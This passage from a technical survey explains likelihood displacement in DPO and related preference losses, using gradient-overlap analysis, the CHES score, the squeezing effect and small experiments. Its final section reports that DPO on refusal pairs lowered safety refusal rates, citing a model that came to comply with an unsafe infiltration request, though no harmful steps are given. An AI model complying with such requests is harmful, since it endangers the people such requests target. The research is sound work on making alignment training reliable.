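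The log-probability of the preferred response falls whenever the inner product of $g^+$ and $g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Suppose $g^+$ = (1, 0) and $g^-$ = (2, 1). The inner product is 2 and $\|g^+\|^2$ is 1, so the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the dispreferred one's by −3, up to a shared scale factor. The margin grows by 2 on the same scale. The margin cannot shrink in such a step because its change is proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. The loss therefore improves whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely.

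An overlap this large is possible only if $g^-$ has a larger norm than $g^+$, and two common circumstances tend to make it larger. Tokens the model already expects have smaller gradients than surprising ones, so fine-tuning on the preferred responses reduces the norm of $g^+$. A response's gradient is also the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a long dispreferred response tends to have a gradient with a large norm.

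Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extend this calculation to most preference losses. If a loss depends only on the two log probabilities, its update always has the form $d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-$. The model and the data determine the gradients, and the choice of loss affects only the two weights, which they call incentive coefficients. The preferred response then changes at the rate

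$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = d^+\|g^+\|^2 - d^-\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$$

DPO and IPO give equal weight to the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the dispreferred one. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, divides each weight by the length of its response, which partly offsets the stronger push from a long dispreferred response. DIL-BCE, a method derived from imitation learning, computes each weight from that response's log ratio to the reference model, so the weight on the preferred response can stay high while the weight on the dispreferred response shrinks.

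The preferred response's probability doesn't fall, and the dispreferred one's doesn't rise, only when the ratio $d^+/d^-$ lies in a range called the disentanglement band. When the gradients overlap positively, the two rates above put the band between $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle/\|g^+\|^2$ and $\|g^-\|^2/\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$. In the example with (1, 0) and (2, 1), it runs from 2 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band for this pair. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients usually overlap positively during fine-tuning. In their runs on Mistral-7B, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, while DIL-BCE largely preserved that of the preferred one. Chen and colleagues' equations describe one pair at one moment, and are used to work out whether a probability rises or falls, not to predict a whole training run.

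### A worked example with No, Never and Yes

Gradient overlap explains when the preferred response's probability falls, but not which other responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues explained both for a simplified model by analyzing its last layer. This layer multiplies the prompt's hidden embedding $h_x$ by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token *z* is its token unembedding $W_z$, and the inner product of $W_z$ and $h_x$ is the token's score, or logit.

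The theorems make the simplifying assumption that every hidden embedding is a free parameter. Gradient descent can then update $h_x$ directly, whereas in a real network it updates the weights that produce $h_x$ and the hidden embeddings of every other prompt. The theorems also assume that gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps.

For a pair of single-token responses, the gradient of the margin with respect to $h_x$ is $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Training therefore moves the hidden embedding in that direction, toward the preferred token and away from the dispreferred one. Every other token's logit also changes, depending on how its unembedding aligns with that direction.

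Consider a model that can answer No, Never or Yes, with No preferred to Never:

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 1) | 0.70 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (1, 2) | 0.05 | −2 | 0.007 |
| Yes | (1, −1) | 0.25 | +1 | 0.72 |

The starting probabilities also depend on a bias for each token, which training does not change. If the unembeddings stay fixed and the hidden embedding moves one unit along No minus Never, which is (0, −1), each token's logit changes by the inner product of its unembedding with this direction. Multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.258 for No, 0.007 for Never and 0.680 for Yes, and dividing by their sum of 0.944 gives the new probabilities. The ratio of No to Never has risen from 14 to about 38, so the preference loss has fallen,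 but the model now answers Yes with probability about 0.72.

Subtracting Never from No removes the large part they share and leaves the difference between a mild and an emphatic negative. Yes lies further in that direction than No does. If the pair were No over Yes, the difference would be (0, 2), which points the opposite way. Moving one unit in that direction would raise the probability of No to 0.80 and that of Never to 0.16, and cut that of Yes to 0.04.

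### What the single-token theorems add

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues covers the case in which the unembeddings train as well. An intermediate step of their proof shows the two effects separately:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = w\Big[\big\langle W_{y^+} - \bar W,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\big\rangle + \big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\,\|h_x\|^2\Big]$$

Here *w* is a positive factor that depends on the loss, and $\bar W$ is the average of the token unembeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. The inner product comes from moving the hidden embedding and can have either sign. The term with $\|h_x\|^2$ comes from changing the unembeddings and is never negative. So in this setting, only movement of the hidden embedding can lower the preferred token's probability.

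At the start of the No and Never example, $\bar W$ is (1, 0.55) and the inner product is −0.45. The other term is $0.35\,\|h_x\|^2$, so the probability of No initially falls only if $\|h_x\|^2$ is below about 1.3. Similar unembeddings push the preferred token's probability down, but it falls only if this push is stronger than the upward one.

Expanding the inner product gives the two quantities the theorem identifies as causes of displacement. The first is $\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle$, the alignment between the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The second is the alignment of the remaining tokens with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which has a larger effect when those tokens are already likely.

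Theorem 2 describes where the probability goes. The log probability of any token $z$ other than $y^+$ and $y^-$ grows at a rate proportional to $\langle W_z, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$, plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. Tokens whose unembedding vectors point along $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ therefore gain the most in relative terms, whether or not they resemble the preferred token.

The difference vector has one component along $W_{y^+}$ and one perpendicular to it. Razin and colleagues measured both for the token pairs in their single-prompt experiments, in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The perpendicular component was larger for every model and pair. Since directions among unembeddings often correspond to aspects of meaning, the size of the perpendicular component helps explain how probability can shift to a token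 with the opposite meaning.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

Theorem 3 extends the analysis to responses of many tokens. If the two responses differ from their first token onward, they share a hidden embedding only at that token, where the model has read nothing but the prompt. Each later position has its own hidden embedding, which the theory treats as a separate parameter. The two responses still share the unembedding matrix, and this adds a new downward push on the preferred response, which grows with

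$$\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\big\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^+|}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^+_{<k'}}\big\rangle$$

The vector $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the response. Each coefficient α lies between −2 and 2 and compares the model's prediction errors at two positions. The error at a position is the one-hot vector for the actual token minus the model's predicted probabilities. If two errors point in similar directions, their coefficient is positive. In the single-token case, changes to the unembeddings could only make the preferred token more likely. With longer responses, they can make the preferred response less likely, because the update for a position in the dispreferred response also affects positions in the preferred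 response with similar hidden embeddings.

Razin and colleagues calculated these coefficients for three models and two preference datasets and found that more than 69% were positive on average. They set all of them to one, which turns the expression into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^{\pm} = \sum_{k} h_{x,y^{\pm}_{<k}}$$

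The score has the same form as the overlap condition for gradients, with summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

CHES is asymmetric, unlike most similarity measures. If $H^+$ is (2, 1) and $H^-$ is (4, 1), the score is 9 − 5 = 4. Swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses gives 9 − 17 = −8. Length contributes to this asymmetry. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated chat responses, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is often the longer one. A length-normalized version divides the first term by $|y^+||y^-|$ and the second by $|y^+|^2$.

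### Testing the score

The score sets nearly a third of the coefficients to the wrong sign, which could have made it useless, so Razin and colleagues tested it on real preference data. They scored 5,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback pairs with each model and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest scores, the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO, for one pass with β = 0.1, and measured the change in the average log probability of that subset's preferred responses. They ran each configuration three times.

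Ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Displacement was severe in the highest-scoring subsets, while preferred responses in the lowest-scoring ones became more likely. The pattern held for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. It also held with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

Two other similarity measures did not predict displacement when tested with the same procedure. One was normalized edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. With both measures, the preferred responses became more likely at almost every percentile, and the few declines were small.

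This is good evidence that CHES identifies the pairs responsible for displacement early in training. One pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32 is only 16 updates, so we can't infer much about longer runs from this result. The score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer, so comparing it with the difference in length alone would help show how much the hidden embeddings add. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because filtering data by the length-normalized score also reduced harmful displacement.

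### Earlier explanations

Before the CHES score, researchers had blamed displacement on several features of the training data or the model. Razin and colleagues compare these explanations with their own results:

- **Small edit distance.** Pal and colleagues (2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs with nearly identical wording can cause displacement. The percentile test suggests that this does not carry over to ordinary preference data, where responses with different wording can still have similar hidden embeddings.
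- **Limited capacity.** Tajwar and colleagues (2024) suggested that a model may lack the capacity to separate the responses. But displacement also occurs when an 8-billion-parameter model trains on a single pair of one-token responses, which it has ample capacity to tell apart.
- **Many training samples.** The same single-pair result shows that a large dataset is not necessary for displacement, although it can make the problem worse.
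- **Initial fine-tuning.** Another 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues attributed displacement to fine-tuning before DPO. It also occurs in models that skip this stage.

A further theorem explains how training on one prompt's preference pair can lower the probability of another prompt's preferred response. This can happen when one prompt's preferred token is the other's dispreferred token, but it can also happen when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose prompt A has the preferred answer "No," and prompt B has "Sure" preferred to "Maybe." If the prompts' hidden embeddings are positively aligned and the model currently gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on A, training on B raises the score of "Sure" on both prompts, which shifts some probability from "No" to "Sure" on A. In the subset of prompts that Razin and colleagues examined, all the hidden embeddings were positively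 aligned.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) observed that the probabilities of preferred responses, dispreferred responses and paraphrases of both all fell during DPO. They explain where the probability went by describing a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely token concentrates probability on the token that was most likely before the update.

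The effect follows from the softmax function. Consider one next-token distribution in which token *i* has probability $p_i$, and hold the hidden embedding fixed. A gradient step that lowers the log probability of token *y* changes the logits as follows:

$$z_i \to z_i + a\,p_i \quad (i \neq y), \qquad z_y \to z_y + a\,p_y - a$$

where *a* is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden embedding. Every token except *y* gets a boost in proportion to its current probability. After the softmax, the new probabilities are

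$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{a p_i}}{S} \quad (i \neq y), \qquad p_y' = \frac{p_y\,e^{a(p_y-1)}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,e^{a p_j} + p_y\,e^{a(p_y-1)}$$

A token other than *y* gains probability only if its factor $e^{a p_i}$ exceeds *S*, the average factor weighted by probability. The most likely token other than *y* has the largest factor, so it always gains probability, and *y* always loses it. If *y* is very unlikely, it contributes almost nothing to *S*. The most likely token then largely determines *S*, and tokens with moderate probabilities can lose probability because their factors are below *S*.

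The table shows one step with *a* = 1 on a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.083, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A spreads its lost probability over all the other tokens. This suggests why the source of the data matters. In data from another model or a person, the dispreferred response often contains tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability, while on-policy data contains mostly high-probability tokens.

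Ren and Sutherland found the same patterns in a small classifier with 50 classes. When they lowered the probability of a class that started at about $10^{-5}$, the most likely class gained probability and even the other fairly likely classes lost it. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models typically have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

### Evidence from language models

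To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the two responses as well as paraphrases, answers to other questions and random word sequences.

Paraphrases of the preferred response lost likelihood faster than the preferred response, which training pushed up directly, but more slowly than paraphrases of the dispreferred response. The upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one therefore spread to similar texts outside the training data, but this could not explain why the likelihood of nearly all texts fell so quickly.

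They then fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and added up the log probabilities of the token it rated most likely at each position. Over eight passes of DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, the log probability of preferred responses rose from about −130 to −90 during ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

This shows that the model's next-token distributions became much more concentrated. It does not show that any single response gained that much probability, because the top choices at successive positions need not form a coherent text. It also suggests how a preferred response can lose probability even if many of its tokens are the model's first choice, since a few other tokens in the response may lose enough probability to outweigh any gains on the rest.

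To test the cause more directly, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one copy of the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer unlikely. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and those of the model's top choices rose less. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku in 60%. The extra fine-tuning also trained the model on more text, so reduced squeezing may not fully explain the higher win rates.

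By contrast, longer fine-tuning on preferred responses alone made probabilities fall faster during DPO. Displacement can therefore occur without initial fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can make it worse, as both the squeezing and gradient-overlap explanations predict.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends this analysis to models that process images and text. It links squeezing to "easy negatives," which are dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO's loss is small for such pairs and its gradient shrinks, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

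### Does squeezing cause displacement?

The derivation of squeezing includes only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If both responses are single tokens following the same prompt, and the hidden embedding is fixed, the upward push changes the logits by $a(e_{y^+} - p)$ and the downward push changes them by $a(p - e_{y^-})$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a one at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The sum is $a(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$. The $p$ terms, which caused squeezing, cancel, so the preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls, and the other logits stay the same.

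Razin and colleagues therefore proved that displacement cannot occur in this setting and concluded that squeezing does not fully explain it. Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation when both pushes act in the same context, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In ordinary responses, the contexts differ after the first token where the two texts diverge, so no upward push exactly offsets the downward push on a later token of the dispreferred response. Ren and Sutherland left the details of how the two pushes interact to future work.

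The two accounts can therefore apply to different parts of the same response. At the first token where the two responses differ, they share the same context, so squeezing through the unembeddings cancels and the movement of the hidden embedding matters. At later tokens, the cancellation is incomplete, so squeezing can contribute.

### Where the accounts send the lost probability

Squeezing favors tokens that were already likely, whatever they mean. The embedding account favors tokens aligned with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, even if they were unlikely at the start. The No and Never example separates the two predictions:

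| Token | Start | Hidden embedding moves along No minus Never | Downward push on Never alone, fixed hidden embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Never | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The last column uses the squeezing formula with *a* = 1. No was already the top choice, so squeezing alone makes it more likely and cannot explain a switch from No to Yes here. In the single-prompt experiments, the preferred token also tended to hold most of the probability before it fell, which favors the embedding account for one-token answers.

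For full-length responses, squeezing gives the more definite prediction, which is that the model should increasingly produce its own most confident continuations. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. In Razin and colleagues' theorem for longer responses, how much the probability of an unseen response grows depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the two training responses, and on coefficients whose signs are hard to predict for a general response. The CHES score therefore predicts how far a preferred response's probability will fall, but not whether that probability will go to a paraphrase or to something harmful.

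The incentive coefficients of Chen and colleagues also don't show where the lost probability goes, because their equations track only the two responses in the pair. To tell the accounts apart in a real model, researchers would need to record which tokens gain probability at each position. They could then check whether those tokens were already the model's top choices or were aligned with the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens.

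## Small experiments that track where the probability goes

When a model can give only a few responses, researchers can list the probability of each one before and after training and see which unseen responses become more likely. They can do the same with a full language model if every answer is a single token. Longer responses are too numerous to list, so researchers rely on indirect measurements for them.

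### Grids of prompts and responses

Xu and colleagues tested their theorem on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had its own correct response. They drew preference pairs at random, subject to that rule, and left many responses out of the pairs. They used small neural networks as the language model and the reward model.

DPO made some unseen responses more likely than they were under the reference model. In the one example with numbers, the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave some unseen responses high scores, but PPO kept those responses unlikely and learned the correct answers.

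Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, but this can only be part of the explanation. With eight responses, 0.11 is close to the average probability, and a KL penalty does little to stop such a response from doubling. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a response loses probability only if the reward model scores some other response higher. So PPO's result probably also depended on a reward model that ranked the correct responses above the unseen ones it overrated. The experiment shows that gradient descent on a real network can reach the kind of solution the proofs allow. Xu and colleagues don't report the total probability of the unseen responses or the spread across runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how common the effect is.

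Ma and colleagues built a larger and less extreme version, with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and saw no apparent problem with unseen responses. In their version, the quality of a response declines smoothly with its distance from the best one, whereas Xu and colleagues treated all wrong answers as equally bad. When they removed 0%, 20% and 40% of the prompt-response combinations from the training data, DPO's average reward was 4.28, 3.98 and 4.71. Ma and colleagues suspect that the problem appears only under extreme preferences and is not severe in practice.

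Their evidence for this is weak. They made the reference model by running 300 steps of DPO, so a comparison with it would not show any probability that moved during those steps. Average reward also does not reliably show where the probability went, because an unseen response next to the best one still has 55% of the best one's utility.

A third grid, in *Rethinking DPO*, had four prompts with four responses each. The training data included one random pair per prompt, leaving the other two responses unseen. DPO raised the probability of unseen responses, most clearly for two of the four prompts. Coverage may explain much of the disagreement, since Ma and colleagues kept at least 60% of the combinations in the data, while this experiment used only one comparison per prompt.

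### A tree of decisions

A grid leaves out the token-by-token structure of a response. Rafailov and colleagues imitated it with a tree in their work on scaling laws. The model chooses one of three actions, three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of these and then trained it on one preference between two of those three. The other 25 sequences appeared in no preference pair.

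The experiments compared DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss reaches zero once the implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the dispreferred one by 1, and the version of IPO tested has its minimum at the same gap. To reach that gap, the ratio of preferred to dispreferred probability has to grow by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and $e^{100}$ when β is 0.01.

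All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to unseen sequences, mostly to a few of them, and the trends were similar at all three values of β. The two sequences in the preference pair could lose much of their probability. IPO and SLiC both target a finite margin, so the effect doesn't depend on the margin growing without bound.

The DPO results were noisy. In one run with β at 0.1, the preferred sequence kept substantial probability, and Rafailov and colleagues repeated that run three more times to show how much the outcome varied. They read the variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. That is plausible, but unstable training of a small network on one pair could produce the same variation. They present the results as curves, without totals. The sequences have no true reward, so the experiment can't show whether the ones that gained probability were worse,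 and it includes no online method for comparison.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues moved to real language models but kept the answers to one token. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, taken from a set of 1,000 about whether the ends justify the means. After one pass of fine-tuning on answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β at 0.1. They did ten runs for each pair of answers, each on a randomly chosen prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step. At least five runs remained in every case.

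The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the remaining runs. A dagger means that some of the tokens whose probability rose most had a clearly different meaning from the preferred token.

| Model | Preference | DPO | DPO without fine-tuning first | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
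| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 † | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 † |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 † | 0.07 → 0.06 † |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 † | 0.46 → 0.36 † | 0.62 → 0.59 † |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 † | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 † |

These falls are easy to misread because they usually start from a probability reached during training, not the one before it. Razin and colleagues also list the tokens whose probability had increased most since the start of training at steps 5, 25 and 100. In four of the six DPO cases, the preferred token still had one of the three largest gains at step 100 in every run they kept, with average gains between 0.18 and 0.86. Its probability had risen steeply in the first few steps and then fallen part of the way back. Their definition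 of likelihood displacement compares the model before and after training, so these four cases do not count as displacement over the full 100 steps. The two exceptions are No over Never on OLMo-1B and Yes over No on Llama-3-8B.

The OLMo-1B case is the clearest example of probability going to an opposite answer. By step 5, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the top three gainers in all eight runs. By step 25, the biggest gainer was "no" in lower case with a space before it, up 0.90 on average. By step 100, that token was up 0.40, and "No" with a space before it was up 0.44. The model therefore shifted toward the opposite answer first and then settled on other spellings of the preferred one, so stopping training after five steps would have left a model that leaned toward "Yes".

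Other experiments give weaker evidence that probability shifts to tokens with opposite meanings. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yeah" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in one run of ten, and "yes" was among them in two, with an average gain of only 0.004. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in one run of five.

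Without fine-tuning first, the falls on Llama-3-8B were about as large, but tokens with a different meaning were prominent only on Gemma-2B. The IPO column can't be used to rank the two methods, because Razin and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth to keep IPO stable. They also found similar DPO results with a learning rate five times as high or half as high. Even so, a hundred updates on one prompt is very different from ordinary training, which typically uses each pair once or a few times.

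### The combined probability of a pair

The decline in each pair's combined probability that *Rethinking DPO* found comes from an experiment with full-length responses. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked

$$\log\big(\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Under DPO, both responses became less likely, the dispreferred one faster.

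For long responses, the combined value is closer to a measurement of the preferred response alone than of probability moving to unseen responses. If the two log probabilities are −250 and −260, the log of the summed probabilities is −249.99995. The pair also holds only about $10^{-109}$ of the total probability, so its decline frees almost no probability for other responses. The decline matters only if many similar responses fall as well. The researchers consider this likely but didn't measure it. The paraphrases that Ren and Sutherland tracked did lose likelihood, which supports the assumption.

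Xu and colleagues had traced DPO's weakness with unseen responses to its offline training. *Rethinking DPO* puts part of the blame on the loss itself, and tests this by changing the loss while keeping the same stored pairs. Bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces the dispreferred response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y^- \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

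$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The mixture's probability for the dispreferred response can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, so pushing the policy's probability for that response toward zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount. Any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of the preferred response. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability one.

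The same limit puts a floor under the preferred response. Training starts at the reference model, where the mixture equals the reference probability. If the loss never rises after that, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y^- \mid x)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The mixture is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, so $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the preferred response can lose at most half of its original probability.

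The two outcomes in the earlier example had the same DPO loss, but their BDPO losses differ. With λ at 0.5, the BDPO loss is 0.693 before training. It rises slightly, to about 0.695, when displacement lowers the preferred response's probability to 0.20, and falls to about 0.640 when that probability increases to 0.667.

BDPO also weights the downward push less than the upward one, whereas DPO weights them equally. BDPO multiplies the downward weight by $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y^- \mid x)$, which starts at λ and shrinks toward zero as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. With λ at 0.5, the upward push starts at twice the weight of the downward one, which makes displacement less likely when the two gradients overlap.

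In the Qwen runs, BDPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and kept the combined probability high and stable. DPO used the same stored pairs, so offline data can't be the whole cause of the decline under DPO. BDPO has no more information about unseen responses than DPO does, but its loss is harder to reduce by lowering the preferred response's probability. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded from a simplified model of training that PPO's advantage on unseen responses may come less from its loss than from its regularization toward the reference model. The two findings are compatible, since either a KL penalty or a different offline loss can rule out some of the bad solutions.

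On IFEval, a test of instruction following, BDPO's total score was 27.15 against DPO's 25.25 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter model. These scores come from one run per configuration, so chance could account for differences of this size. The floor on the preferred response's probability also assumes a single preference pair and a loss that never rises during training, and neither condition holds exactly in a real run.

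### Length as a trace of the shift

Another approach is to sample responses from the trained model and look for a trait that has changed. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) did this with length. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each of two human preference datasets and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than the dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for Reddit post summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data.

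On the dialogue data with β at 0.1, the DPO model's answers became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of an epoch. This is good evidence that DPO moved probability to a kind of response that the preference pairs barely cover.

Park and colleagues then looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. They concluded that the implicit reward fails outside its training data much as an explicit reward model does.

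But part of that correlation may be mechanical. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and when the trained model writes the text, each token's expected contribution is β times a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have more implicit reward even if training didn't push the model toward longer answers. The correlation also appeared in models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty, although their answers stayed much closer in length to the fine-tuned model's. So the doubling of answer length is stronger evidence of a shift than the 30% to 46% figure.

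Park and colleagues studied a single model size. Rafailov and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, and more when β held the model closer to its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to its reference, relies on simple features such as length.

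## Full-size models: when displacement is unsafe and when it is harmless

In a chat model, a preferred response can lose probability to any of an enormous number of other replies. To find out whether such a loss can be dangerous, Razin and colleagues chose a task in which the model either refuses an unsafe request or complies with it.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them, a situation developers often face because they run several rounds of preference training on the same model. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model from the benchmark's creators labeled each response a refusal or a non-refusal. If exactly one was a refusal,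 it became the preferred response. If the labels matched, a separate reward model chose the preferred response. The models were trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

DPO made both models less safe. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar. During training, the DPO loss and the likelihood of the preferred responses both fell. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives the example of a request for steps a terrorist organization could take to infiltrate a government agency. Gemma refused the request before training and complied afterward.

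This is partly because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair trains the model to prefer one refusal to another, but does not indicate whether refusing is better than complying. It resembles the earlier example, where training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

Only a mixed pair, with one refusal and one non-refusal, teaches the model to refuse, and there can't have been many of those. The refusal rate across a set of pairs is the share with two refusals plus half the share that are mixed. If Llama's sampled responses had the same 74.4% refusal rate as the model overall, and at least 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, then at most about 9% were mixed and at least 21% contained two non-refusals. On those non-refusal pairs, training taught the model to prefer one harmful reply over another.

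Those harmful pairs could have reduced refusals without any displacement, so Razin and colleagues trained the models on each kind of same-label pair separately. Refusal rates dropped both times, including when every response in the data was a refusal. That training set contained no harmful replies to learn from, so its result is the experiment's strongest evidence that probability moved from refusals to unseen harmful replies.

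Breaking the ties at random instead of with the reward model led to similar results. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the models' shift toward compliance, that the reward model scored the milder refusal in each pair higher.

The pairs came from the same model that the researchers then trained, so they were on-policy at the start, and unfamiliar data was not the cause either. When the training responses came from a range of other models and people had labeled them, the preferred responses gained likelihood and the models did not lose their refusals. The similarity of the two responses is also a more natural explanation than squeezing, because on-policy responses contain few unlikely tokens.

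The training data contained only unsafe prompts and did not reward helpfulness, so the tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness common in safety training can't explain these drops. However, real safety training usually mixes in many other prompts and more pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful reply. The experiment shows that DPO with an ordinary recipe can undo refusals, but not how often this happens in practice.

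### Later safety training on other data

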